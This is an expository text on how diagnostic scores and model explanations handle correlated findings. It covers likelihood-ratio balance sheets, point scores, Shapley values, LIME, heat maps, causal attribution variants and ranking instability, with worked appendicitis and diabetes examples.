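Developers who can't get joint data sometimes build a score from published odds ratios. *A meta-analysis-informed diagnostic stratification tool for invasive pulmonary aspergillosis* describes one for a fungal lung infection in patients with a severe viral fever. Its developers had no individual records from the earlier studies, so they pooled the odds ratios for neurological symptoms, intensive care and corticosteroid treatment, and applied one shrinkage factor to them all. They acknowledge that the resulting points are not regression weights. But patients with neurological symptoms are probably more likely to be in intensive care, and a single shrinkage factor can't correct specifically for that overlap.

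One advantage of odds ratios over likelihood ratios is that they can stay the same when a risk factor is more common in one place than another. In Newman and Kohn's example, being uncircumcised has an odds ratio of about 10 for urinary infection in baby boys with a fever. If infection is rare, that same odds ratio gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 where one boy in ten is uncircumcised and about 1.1 where nine in ten are.

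### The balance sheet of Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones

Andersson (2003) wanted to build a diagnostic score from about eight findings, all correlated in some way, and to express each finding as a likelihood ratio. In *adjustment of diagnostic Likelihood Ratio's for covariates*, a message to a statistics mailing list, he asked how to adjust the ratios for the correlation.

David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones had published a method almost twenty years earlier, in *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (1984). They developed it for GLADYS, the Glasgow dyspepsia system. Knill-Jones, Crean and colleagues call GLADYS a computer-based decision aid in *Evaluation of a statistical diagnostic system (GLADYS)* (1988). It interviewed patients by computer, and one version had 309 questions, so some answers were bound to overlap.

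The method combines likelihood ratios with regression.

1. **Calculate crude weights.** For each finding, the developer takes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio when present and when absent, ignoring all other findings.

2. **Enter them for each patient.** A patient with the finding gets the weight for its presence and a patient without it gets the weight for its absence. If nobody recorded the finding, the patient gets 0.

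3. **Fit a regression to the crude weights.** The formula is log odds = a + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + …, where w₁ and w₂ are the crude weights.

4. **Shrink.** The developer multiplies each crude weight by its β. A β of 1 leaves the weight unchanged, and a β of 0.5 halves it.

For the invented patients, β is 0.65 for each blood test and 1 for migration of pain. A raised test therefore adds 3.9 decibans instead of 6.0, a normal test subtracts 3.9 instead of 6.0, and migration keeps its full weight.

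GLADYS displayed the adjusted weights as a balance sheet, with evidence for a disease on one side and evidence against it on the other. For a patient with two raised blood tests whose pain has not migrated, it would look like this:

| Evidence for appendicitis | Decibans | Evidence against | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised white cells | +3.9 | Pain has not migrated | −3.0 |
| Raised C-reactive protein | +3.9 | | |
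| Total for | +7.8 | Total against | −3.0 |

The balance is +4.8. Adding the starting value of −6.0 gives −1.2, or a probability of 43%, which is the actual share of such patients with appendicitis. The crude weights would have given 67%. The display is as easy to read as a ledger of separate weights, and a doctor can still check its arithmetic. But she can't check the 3.9 against the literature unless the program also shows the crude weight and the shrinkage factor. Showing all three would be easy and would tell her which findings overlapped in the developer's data.

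A balance sheet for duodenal ulcer could start from the Glasgow group's series of 1,540 patients, collected between 1974 and 1987 and described in *A database on dyspepsia* by Crean, Holden and colleagues. Duodenal ulcer was the main diagnosis in 26% of these patients, which gives a starting value of −4.5 decibans.

Researchers still use the method. Buyze, De Weggheleire and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of predictive models for hepatitis C co-infection among HIV patients*, applied a version of it to 3,045 patients in Cambodia, of whom 106 had hepatitis C. These are some of their likelihood ratios for a finding that is present, with the shrinkage factors they imply:

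| Finding | Crude ratio | Adjusted ratio | Shrinkage factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low platelets | 3.46 | 1.69 | 0.42 |
| Raised AST (a liver enzyme) | 2.21 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| High AST-to-platelet index | 3.88 | 2.42 | 0.65 |
| Age 50 or over | 2.25 | 2.18 | 0.96 |
| Partner or household member with liver disease | 3.21 | 3.62 | 1.10 |

The index is calculated from AST and platelets, so the top three lines contain only two measurements. The crude ratios on those lines multiply to 30, and the adjusted ratios multiply to 6. Age overlaps little with the other findings, so its ratio barely changes. Liver disease in the household becomes slightly stronger evidence, which could not happen with a method that only discounts evidence.

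Buyze and colleagues point out that the method shrinks the weights for presence and absence by the same factor and does not allow for interactions. A single factor could not correct the weights for the urine dipstick, because in patients already suspected of infection a positive result counted for less and a negative result counted for more.

In 1982, Adelin Albert proposed another use of regression, which gives one adjusted likelihood ratio for a whole combination of results. He subtracted the log odds of disease in the study from the log odds that the regression predicts for the patient, which is the same as dividing the predicted odds by the study's odds. For two raised blood tests, the predicted odds are 1.5 and the study's odds are 0.25, so the joint ratio is 6. The ratio is 1 for one raised test and 1/6 for two normal tests. If both tests are raised, a family doctor whose patients have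 a 5% prior can multiply the prior odds by 6 and get a probability of 24%, whereas assuming independence would give 46%. The method explains less than a balance sheet does because it gives a single number for all the findings.

### From weights to points

Migration of pain also has an odds ratio of 6 (3 divided by 0.5). All three of the invented patient's findings therefore have the same fitted weight, and a doctor can simply count them.

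| Findings present | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 11% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 82% |

Using points loses nothing here. A developer who assumed independence would have given about 3 points to each blood test and 2 to migration.

Developers have to round the weights, and they do this in different ways. A common method, used in *Predicting postpartum diastasis recti abdominis using early-pregnancy abdominal wall ultrasound radiomics*, is to divide every weight by the smallest one and round to the nearest whole number. Buyze and colleagues instead round the natural logarithm of the adjusted ratio, which gives 1 point to both low platelets (ratio 1.69) and liver disease in the household (ratio 3.62).

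Convenience can shape a score's point values as much as the data do. *Development and validation of a prognostic tool* describes the PE-SCORE, which predicts short-term outcomes for patients with a blood clot in the lungs. Every predictor gets 1 point except high creatinine (a sign of poor kidney function), which gets 2. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.37 for creatinine and 4.00 for an abnormal heart rhythm. On a log scale, creatinine is only 1.2 times as strong, but it gets twice the points. The developers noted that this made the scale run from 0 to 10, like many others. Such points may still predict well, but they are a poor guide to how much each finding matters.

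The Alvarado score for appendicitis (1986) has 10 points. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count score 2 each. Migration of pain, loss of appetite, nausea or vomiting, rebound pain, fever and a "left shift" (a higher share of neutrophils, a type of white cell) score 1 each. Doctors commonly treat a score below 5 as making appendicitis unlikely and a score of 7 or more as a reason to consider surgery. *The Alvarado score for predicting acute appendicitis* (Ohle and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 42 studies. The score had a sensitivity of 99% at the cut-off of 5 and a specificity of 81% at the cut-off of 7. It overestimated the risk in women at every level.

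Alvarado based the points on how accurate each finding was by itself, not on a regression. Four of the 10 points come from a raised white cell count, a left shift and fever, which are all responses to inflammation. A woman with a pelvic infection could easily have all three. This may partly explain why the score overestimates women's risk, although women also have more conditions that resemble appendicitis.

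The PORT score for pneumonia uses regression weights. It predicts death, not a diagnosis, but its unit is unusually easy to understand because a patient starts with one point for each year of age. In Newman and Kohn's list of the other items, being female subtracts 10 points, cancer adds 30, rapid breathing adds 20, and low oxygen adds 10. A 70-year-old woman with rapid breathing therefore has 80 points, in a band where 2.8% of patients died within 30 days. Low oxygen would raise her score to 90, which is still in that band. Among patients with 91 to 130 points, 8.2% died, and above 130, 29.2% died. A doctor might be surprised that low oxygen adds no more than ten years of age does. It would probably add more if the score did not already include rapid breathing and acidic blood, which often accompany it.

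A developer can also measure the risk at each score directly, which corrects for some of the rounding. In the Cambodian data, 16 of the 2,119 patients with a negative score had hepatitis C, compared with 11 of the 18 patients with 4 or more points. Testing everyone with a score of 0 or above would find 90 of the 106 infections by testing 30% of the patients. However, these are the same patients whose data produced the score, and scores usually perform worse on new patients. Seymour and colleagues cite a review of four major journals in which two thirds of prediction studies had not tested their predictions on new patients.

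The choice of findings often matters more than the rounding. Tshomba, Mukadi-Bamuleka and colleagues (2022), in *Development of Ebola virus disease prediction scores*, used the Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones method on 10,432 people with suspected Ebola. A score based on symptoms and signs alone had an AUC of 0.71. Adding demographic information and contact with other cases raised it to 0.88.

Newer methods search for whole-number points directly. RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, searches for the points that fit the data best within limits such as whole numbers from −5 to 5, with a penalty for each finding it uses. It can prove that no other score within those limits does better, but the search can take a long time. FasterRisk, which Rudin and other colleagues published in 2022, is faster but doesn't provide that proof. It finds a small set of findings with decimal weights that fits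 the data well, swaps findings in and out to collect other sets that fit almost as well, and then tries many ways of scaling and rounding each set's weights.

These methods avoid damage from careless rounding, but their short lists of findings can mislead. If two findings overlap heavily, the penalty tends to make the program drop one, and a doctor may then conclude that the missing test is useless when it is only redundant. FasterRisk's collection of alternative scores can correct this impression if the developer shows it. For example, one score might use white cells and another C-reactive protein, with nearly the same accuracy.

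### A curve for each finding

The scores so far treat a slightly raised white cell count and a very high one alike. A generalized additive model replaces the single weight with a curve, so that the contribution can rise steeply at first and then level off, or be high at both ends. With pairs included, the formula is

log odds = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where f₁ is the curve for the first finding and f₁₂ is a surface for two findings together, which a program can draw as a coloured grid. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, note that for data in tables, curves and pairs are often enough to match the most accurate models. The pneumonia model that learned the asthma pattern was of this kind.

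The explainable boosting machine is a popular way of fitting such a model. It corrects its predictions slightly using one finding alone, then the next, and cycles through all the findings thousands of times. The corrections for each finding add up to that finding's curve. The program then looks for pairs of findings whose joint effect the curves have missed and adds the strongest of these to the model. It explains a prediction by showing the height of each curve at the patient's value.

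Terms for pairs of findings improve the fit but are hard to interpret one at a time. ACI-TIPI, for example, is a logistic regression that predicts whether an emergency patient's heart is short of blood. A technician enters a few facts, and the machine prints the probability on the patient's heart tracing. Newman and Kohn list its weights, in natural logarithms. Being male adds 0.71 and being over 50 adds 0.67, but being a man over 50 also subtracts 0.43, because the first two weights together overstate the risk. A list of evidence for and against would therefore show "man over 50" as evidence against the diagnosis.

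The same model could be written with a term for women over 50 instead. The weight for being over 50 would then be 0.24, and being a woman over 50 would add a further 0.43. Every patient would get the same probability as before, but the pair would now count as evidence for heart disease. Some programs avoid this ambiguity by moving as much of each effect as possible into the curves for single findings, which is at least a consistent rule.

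### Duplicates, dropped findings and missing tests

If a record contains the same white cell count twice, the regression can determine only the total weight of the two copies. That total is 12.0 decibans, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 16. Splitting it into 6 and 6, 12 and 0, or 20 and −8 gives identical predictions. In the last split, one copy of a raised white cell count appears as evidence against appendicitis.

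When two tests are near-duplicates, only the patients whose results disagree determine how the weight is split between them. The more closely the tests agree, the fewer such patients there are. In the invented data, 80 patients have only white cells raised and 80 have only C-reactive protein raised, with 16 cases of appendicitis in each group. Suppose chance had produced 20 cases in the first group and 12 in the second. The fitted odds ratios would be about 8 and 4 instead of 6 and 6. The probability for a patient with both tests raised would hardly change, but a doctor would see a clearly larger weight for white cells than for C-reactive protein.

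An additive model has the same problem with whole curves, which statisticians call concurvity. Because an explainable boosting machine is fitted in small steps, one finding at a time, it tends to divide the credit fairly evenly among correlated findings. This is more stable, but it makes evidence look weak when the record repeats it. If three fields contain the same white cell count, each gets about 4 decibans instead of one getting 12. A display limited to the largest few terms could then leave out the white cell count. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems et al., 2023) adds a penalty that discourages curves from moving together, so the model tends to use one finding and flatten the curves of its near-copies. This shortens the list, but a doctor may wonder why a test she trusts has no effect.

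Correlation also makes rankings of the findings across all patients less reliable. Enouen and Liu explain that if the inputs are independent, the variation in a model's predictions divides neatly into a share for each curve and each pair. With correlated inputs it doesn't, and the usual substitute for this division can give some curves or pairs a negative share.

Adding or dropping a finding changes the weights of the findings correlated with it. Removing C-reactive protein, for example, raises the odds ratio for white cells from 6 back to 16. A hospital that compares last year's model with this year's may think that white cells have become better evidence, when the developer has only removed another test.

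A missing result causes a similar error in a single patient, and it makes the probability itself wrong. Suppose a patient's white cells are raised and nobody has measured her C-reactive protein. The correct probability is 50%. A balance sheet that enters 0 for the missing test adds only the shrunken 3.9 decibans for white cells and gives 38%. An ordinary regression that codes the missing test as normal does worse, giving 20%, because it treats her as having one raised and one normal test. If her white cells are normal, the balance sheet gives 9%, when the correct probability is 6%.

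Buyze and colleagues justify scoring a missing value as 0 by assuming that it is not predictive. Even if that is true, the weight for white cells is too small when C-reactive protein is missing, because the regression fitted the two findings together and put part of their shared evidence into the weight for C-reactive protein. This hardly mattered in their data, since no finding was missing in more than 13 of the 3,045 patients. It could matter a great deal in an emergency department, where doctors order different tests for different patients.

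If a C-reactive protein result was mixed up and a doctor subtracts its 3.9 decibans by hand, the doctor also gets 38%. To get 50%, the program has to recalculate with a weight for white cells alone. A developer can fit a separate model for each set of available tests, but if any of ten tests may be missing, that takes more than a thousand models.

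## Shapley values and other attribution scores for models that cannot be read

A neural network may have millions of weights, but none of them belongs to a single finding, so they don't show how much each finding counts for or against a diagnosis. An outsider can only change the network's inputs and record how its output changes. Attribution scores condense these experiments into one number per finding. A doctor can easily mistake the list of scores for a tally of the evidence.

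### One patient's Shapley values

The best-known attribution score comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his rule to machine learning as SHAP. In SHAP, the team members are the patient's findings, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its average prediction for all patients.

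Suppose a black-box model has learned the correct probabilities for the two blood tests. Calculating Shapley values requires its predictions given both results, each result alone, and neither.

| Results known | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| White cells raised | 50% |
| C-reactive protein raised | 50% |
| Both raised | 60% |

1. Choose an order and reveal the results one at a time. If white cells come first, they add 30 percentage points and C-reactive protein adds 10.
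2. Do the same for every other order. Here there is only one, in which C-reactive protein adds 30 points and white cells add 10.
3. Average the changes for each finding. Each test gets 20 points.

The average prediction of 20% and the two credits add up to the full 60%. In a ledger, the order of the lines determines which test gets the larger weight. The Shapley value averages over all the orders, so no order has to be chosen. On the deciban scale, each test gets 3.9, the average of 6.0 and 1.8. This is the same as its weight in the Glasgow balance sheet.

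With more findings, it is quicker to go through sets than orders. Write v(S) for the prediction when the model knows only the findings in the set S, and n for the number of findings. The Shapley value of finding j is

φ(j) = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of findings in S. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, explain the fraction as the chance that exactly the findings in S come before j in a random order. With three findings it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. If the invented patient's pain has also migrated, this finding adds 22.9 points when it comes first, 25 after either blood test and 21.8 after both, so its Shapley value is 23.2. Each blood test gets 19.3, and the three credits raise the probability from 20% to 82%.

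The number of sets doubles with each added finding. The Sepsis ImmunoScore's 22 inputs would give more than four million sets, so programs usually take shortcuts, such as sampling the sets at random. A sampled explanation can change from one run to the next, even for the same patient and model. Conti and colleagues therefore treat the output of SHAP as a random quantity.

Much of the appeal of Shapley's rule comes from a proof that it is the only rule with all four properties listed in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026). The credits add up to the total, findings that contribute equally get equal credit, a finding that contributes nothing gets none, and when two games are added together, each finding's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

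Biccari and colleagues prove that the four properties can hold for a model with several outputs only if each output has its own set of credits. A program that gives probabilities for appendicitis, pelvic infection and kidney stones therefore needs three charts. The appendicitis chart alone doesn't explain why the program prefers appendicitis to pelvic infection, but subtracting the pelvic infection chart from it does.

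### LIME and heat maps

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also explains one case at a time. It makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the black box's prediction for each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those predictions. The simple model's weights are the explanation. For an image, LIME masks patches instead of changing values. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn that the result may depend on the settings. A large weight for C-reactive protein means the black box's output changes a lot when LIME alters that value for a patient like this one. The doctor can't learn from this weight how common a raised value is in appendicitis, what the prior was, or which other diagnosis the black box might have given.

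Heat maps show which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, works backwards from the predicted diagnosis to a late layer of the network and estimates how much each region mattered. The map gives a location but not the feature that mattered there, and the location may also be wrong. Durak and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion that experts had marked only 41% of the time. Two related methods scored 30% and 35%. We can't tell from the score whether a miss means that the map is wrong or that the network used something outside the lesion. Adebayo and colleagues found a more serious problem. When they gradually replaced what a network had learned with random numbers, several popular methods still produced similar maps, which must therefore have depended largely on edges and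 textures in the image.

### Two ways to leave a finding out

The calculation for the two blood tests required the model's output with only one result, but a black box built for two results can't run on one. Training a separate model for every set of findings is usually impractical, so most programs keep the original model and fill in the missing value. When findings are correlated, the attribution scores depend on how the programs fill it in.

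Independent filling draws the missing value from all patients. To find the prediction for raised white cells alone, the program runs the model with C-reactive protein raised, which gives 60%, and normal, which gives 20%. Because 32% of all patients have a raised C-reactive protein, the average is 0.32 × 60% + 0.68 × 20%, or 32.8%. This is well below the true probability of 50%, because the program pairs raised white cells with a normal C-reactive protein far more often than the two occur together in real patients.

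Conditional filling draws the missing value from patients who resemble this one in the known findings. Among patients with raised white cells, 75% also have a raised C-reactive protein, so the calculation is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, which gives the correct 50%.

The two methods still give the same Shapley values here, 20 points for each test, because the model treats the tests alike. They disagree when a model uses one of two correlated findings more than the other, which is clearest when one finding is an exact copy of the other. Suppose the record contains only the white cell count, entered in both a laboratory field and a referral letter. A raised count and a normal one differ by 12 decibans. As in regression, a model can split these between the two entries in any way and still give every real patient the same probability. The table compares three such models for a patient with a raised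 count.

| Weights (laboratory, letter) | Output if only the laboratory entry were raised | Credit with independent filling | Credit with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 8.2 and 0 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| 6 and 6 | 20% | 4.1 and 4.1 | 4.1 and 4.1 |
| 20 and −8 | 86% | 13.6 and −5.4 | 4.1 and 4.1 |

The credits add up to 8.2 decibans rather than 12 because they are measured from the model's average output, and some patients in that average have raised white cells. The models give different outputs only for patients whose count is raised in one entry and normal in the other. No such patients exist if the entries are exact copies, but independent filling still runs the models on them, and the credits differ entirely because of the resulting outputs.

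Conditional filling never creates an impossible patient. Each entry determines the other, so whichever comes first gets all the credit, and the average is half each. But conditional filling also gives the letter 4.1 decibans in the first model, which doesn't use the letter. Shapley's rule gives no credit to a finding that contributes nothing, but contributing here means changing the filled-in predictions v(S). Under conditional filling, a finding can change those predictions just by being a clue to another finding, so the four properties can't determine which method to use.

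Kjersti Aas and colleagues argued in 2021 that independent filling can give badly wrong explanations when findings are correlated, and they developed ways to estimate the conditional version. Dominik Janzing and colleagues had defended independent filling in 2020. They argued that an explanation of a model should show what happens when somebody changes one of the model's inputs, and that a programmer can change one input without changing the others, even if they are closely linked in patients. Also in 2020, Hugh Chen and colleagues thought the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data.

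Chris Frye and colleagues use conditional filling for another reason, which is that they want explanations to respect which findings cause which others. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) agree with them that a method that accounts for the direction of an effect should also account for correlation. Citing Chen's group, they add that the two kinds of filling can give very different results for models that use only a few of many correlated inputs.

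Chen's answer seems the most sensible. For the emergency-department model that relied on an existing order for an abdominal scan, independent filling would give the scan order all the credit, and the fault would be obvious. Conditional filling would give some of the credit to raised white cells, because doctors order more scans for patients who have them, and the chart would look medically reasonable. An auditor should therefore prefer independent filling. A researcher who wants to know which findings carry information about appendicitis should prefer conditional filling, since she doesn't care which of several correlated findings a particular model used. A doctor often wants to know both what the model relied on and which findings are informative, and she has to guess which of these a chart shows if its method isn't named.

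### A large breakfast as evidence against diabetes

Even a correct model and a correctly computed Shapley value can suggest something absurd. In an example by Martin and Haufe, a doctor wants to test a patient for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. The measured glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfasts average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and people with diabetes eat the same breakfasts as everyone else.

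Bayes' rule then gives

P(diabetes given G and C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × (G − 0.4 × C − 109.3)))

For a patient with a glucose of 130, the probability of diabetes is 87% after a breakfast of 40, 21% after one of 60 and 1% after one of 80. This drop is medically sound, because a large breakfast explains the high glucose without diabetes. Probability researchers call this explaining away.

The Shapley values for the patient who ate 80 follow from four probabilities.

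| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.0% |
| Breakfast of 80 | 15.0% |
| Glucose of 130 | 17.7% |
| Both | 1.1% |

Breakfast changes nothing when it comes first and subtracts 16.6 points when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −8.3. Glucose adds 2.7 points when it comes first and subtracts 13.9 when it comes second, so its value is −5.6. A reader who sees −8.3 beside breakfast carbohydrate might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Filling in missing values independently would also give breakfast a negative value.

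Breakfast alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it carries no weight as evidence. It matters only because it is correlated with glucose, both among people with diabetes and among people without it. The same kind of correlation caused double counting in the blood tests, but here ignoring it would leave out useful evidence.

Martin and Haufe also construct a case in which a real risk factor appears protective. A higher body mass index makes diabetes more likely, but it also directly raises glucose and average blood sugar. When the model has both sugar measurements, a high body mass index partly accounts for high readings that would otherwise point to diabetes. Its conventional Shapley values are therefore mostly negative, as if a higher body mass index lowered the risk.

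Their correction separates the finding that gets the credit from the findings that form its background. The program observes the finding, but imagines that somebody has set the background findings to their values. In place of the usual change in prediction, the formula uses

E[Y given X, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)]

where E is the expected value, X is the finding and do(S) means setting the findings in S from outside. Suppose a doctor brought the patient's glucose to 130 with an infusion. The value of 130 would then reveal nothing about either breakfast or diabetes, so learning about the breakfast would not change the probability of diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets a credit of zero. Setting the breakfast to 80 is different, because glucose still responds to diabetes, and the credit for glucose stays at −5.6 points.

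These credits no longer add up to the full change in the probability, which fell by 13.9 points. The corrected chart accounts for only 5.6 of them. Martin and Haufe accept this in order to remove the misleading sign, but a doctor who looks only at the corrected chart could miss that the breakfast is the main reason the predicted probability of diabetes is low. The correction helps a doctor learn which findings are associated with diabetes but makes this prediction harder to understand.

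It also requires a diagram of which variables cause which others, and the data usually can't supply the knowledge needed to draw one. Martin and Haufe admit that getting a valid diagram often takes expert knowledge. They also assume that no hidden variable influences two variables in the diagram. The two blood tests would violate this assumption, because the inflammation that raises both isn't in the record. The method has to fit two models for each finding and each background set, and it doesn't work directly for images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

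In one experiment, Martin and Haufe recovered the diagrams from data alone. They simulated 3,000 systems with eight inputs each, in which every relationship was linear and the random variation was not bell-shaped. Under these conditions, an existing algorithm can infer the direction of causes, and the corrected scores then avoided the false associations. Medical records seldom meet these conditions. Martin and Haufe's only test on real data used measurements of eight proteins whose causal links biologists had already mapped.

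Other researchers have proposed causal versions of the Shapley value, most of them for a different purpose. Martin and Haufe work out the result each version would give for the breakfast example.

| Version | Credit for breakfast | Credit for glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Shapley values | Misleading | Yes |
| Heskes and colleagues (2020) | Misleading | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues (2022) | None | None |
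| Janzing and colleagues (2024) | None | None |
| Frye and colleagues (2020), modified | None | Yes |
| Martin and Haufe | None | Yes |

Jung's and Janzing's versions of the Shapley value measure how much each input causes the outcome. High glucose is an effect of diabetes in this example, so it correctly gets a score of zero. Most diagnostic findings are effects of the disease, so these versions are unsuitable for explaining diagnoses.

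Frye's version, the asymmetric Shapley value, keeps only the orders in which causes come before their effects. van de Wiel and colleagues use it to explain a model that predicts relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer. They assume that genes influence the stage of the disease and not the reverse. With genes, stage and one other variable, this leaves the three of the six possible orders in which genes come before stage. The genes therefore get credit for the part of their effect that works through the stage. Researchers who add genetic data to a model that already includes the stage often see little improvement and may conclude that genes hardly matter. In one of van de Wiel's simulations, respecting the order raised the genes' importance from half that of another input to twice that of the same input.

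The asymmetric Shapley value is a good measure of how much genes matter for survival if the assumed order is right, but in diagnosis it can hide useful findings. Suppose a disease causes inflammation and the inflammation causes fever. If a test measures the inflammation perfectly, fever's asymmetric value is zero, although fever alone would be good evidence of the disease. Martin and Haufe raise the same objection in general terms.

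### Rankings that change with retraining

Training a model usually involves some randomness, for example in which patients each decision tree sees. If two findings are nearly interchangeable, one training run may rely mostly on the first and the next run mostly on the second. A hospital that retrains its model could then see a different finding ranked as most important, even though the patients and the accuracy are the same.

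Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, that no cleverer method can fully prevent this. They mainly discuss rankings of findings for a whole model, such as a list sorted by average absolute Shapley value. They want a ranking to be faithful (it follows the importance scores of the model it describes), stable (retraining doesn't change it) and complete (it puts one finding of every pair above the other).

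Their proof takes four steps.

1. Assume that one trained model gives white cells the higher score and another gives it to C-reactive protein.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them on top, say white cells.
3. A stable ranking then has to put white cells on top for both models.
4. A faithful ranking of the second model has to put C-reactive protein on top, which is a contradiction.

The argument is valid, and Caraker and colleagues have had a computer check it, but nearly all of its substance is in the first step. They justify that step for findings that are interchangeable in the data, provided that training is random and has no built-in preference between them, so that each order should occur half the time. Correlation alone is not enough. In their own data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the ranking stayed stable because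 age contributed about three times as much. The subtitle's claim that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity" (strong correlation between inputs) is therefore too broad.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed places in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including six of the nine grouped as healthcare-related, though one of those nine is about software defects. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, 93% were unstable.

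The definition is loose, because it is met if only three of the 20 models disagree with the rest about a single pair. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models would meet it by chance about one time in 13, and a large dataset has many pairs that could do so. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models may miss some instability, but they give the chance of detecting it as 60% in one place and 32% in another. The survey provides good evidence that instability is common, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

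One of the more convincing examples comes from a well-known breast cancer dataset, where two measurements of cell nuclei, largest perimeter and largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Across 50 models, their order of importance changed in 48% of comparisons. Published studies of this dataset have reported a definite order.

The remedy is to train many models, average the importance scores and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In simulations with 25 models, this reduced changes of order between correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. The number of models needed depends on how far apart the two scores are. To keep such changes to 5%, Caraker and colleagues require about

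2.71 × (noise / gap)²

models, where the gap is the difference between the two average scores and the noise is how much that difference varies from model to model. For perimeter and area the gap is only about 0.15 times the noise, which implies about 120 models. It would be more sensible to report a tie.

An average describes all the models that the hospital might have trained, but the doctor has a score from only one of them. If that model relies on the referral letter and another relies on the laboratory field, an average that gives each input half the credit is wrong about both models. Caraker and colleagues recognise this and suggest showing the scores of the model in use, with a warning, when somebody needs to investigate that model.

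They also claim that conditional filling does not solve the problem when two findings have equal effects. Their experiment doesn't really test this, because they used a SHAP setting that, as they acknowledge, does not exactly implement conditional filling. In the example of the copied white cell count, conditional filling gave each entry half the credit, whichever model the training had produced. The scores were stable but tied, so they lacked completeness, as they do with averaging.

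Explanations of individual cases can be unstable too. Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models on simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income. For 43% of the rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection differed between models. There is little reason to expect more stable explanations for patients with several overlapping blood tests.

### Reading a chart for one patient

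For the patient with two raised blood tests, a typical chart would start at 20%, show +20 beside each test and end at 60%. This shows only that the model's output is 40 points higher for her than for the average patient in the comparison group, and that Shapley's rule divides the difference equally between the two tests. If the chart also showed a large bar for a scan order, or for a test nobody had ordered, the doctor would have a good reason to distrust the prediction. Spotting such problems is probably the best use of the chart at the bedside. A later section covers trials of what clinicians do with these charts in practice.

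As with a balance sheet, the doctor can't remove a mixed-up result by subtracting its bar. Taking off the 20 points for C-reactive protein leaves 40%, but the right answer is 50%. She also can't compare a bar with a likelihood ratio from a published study, because the bar's length depends on the other findings in the model and on the patients in the comparison group. In the model that puts all 12 decibans on the laboratory's white cell count, independent filling gives a raised count 8.2 decibans if 32% of the comparison patients have one, but only 2.4 if 80% do, even though the patient, the model and the prediction are the same.

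The bars also do not show what would happen if the finding were treated. A drug that lowers C-reactive protein does nothing for an inflamed appendix, even if the test has a long bar. A finding may have a negative bar because it explains another finding away, as the large breakfast did. The bar for a valuable test may be short because the test shares credit with three others.

When two explanation methods give different charts, Durak and colleagues advise radiologists against believing the one that makes more medical sense, because that defeats the purpose of using explanations to check a model. They recommend looking at the validation data, reporting the disagreement to the vendor and judging the case independently.

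An attribution chart also can't reveal double counting. Suppose a black box treats the two blood tests as independent. It gives the patient 80% instead of 60%, and its average prediction is 23% instead of 20%, so each test now gets 28 points. Every number on the chart is too high, even though the chart is faithful to the model, the credits add up exactly and both tests point in the expected direction.

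## Grouped findings and Bayesian networks

A chart with a separate bar for each blood test doesn't show the doctor that the tests give largely the same information. A program can show this by putting correlated findings on one line or by drawing a diagram of what connects them.

### One line for correlated findings

For the invented patient with abdominal pain, the program would merge the lines for white cells and C-reactive protein and use their joint weight.

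| Entry | Weight (decibans) | Running total | Probability of appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | −6.0 | 20% |
| Inflammation tests (white cells raised, C-reactive protein raised) | +7.8 | +1.8 | 60% |
| Migration of pain | +4.8 | +6.6 | 82% |

The result is 82%, not the 92% from counting the tests separately. Regression also gives 82%, but its two lines of +3.9 are wrong when one test is missing. A grouped ledger avoids this error if the program stores a joint weight for every state of the group.

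| State of the two tests | Joint weight |
|---|---|
| Both raised | +7.8 |
| One raised, one normal | 0.0 |
| Both normal | −7.8 |
| One raised, the other not measured | +6.0 |
| One normal, the other not measured | −6.0 |

If the C-reactive protein result turns out to belong to another patient, the program replaces +7.8 with +6.0, and the probability drops to the correct 75%.

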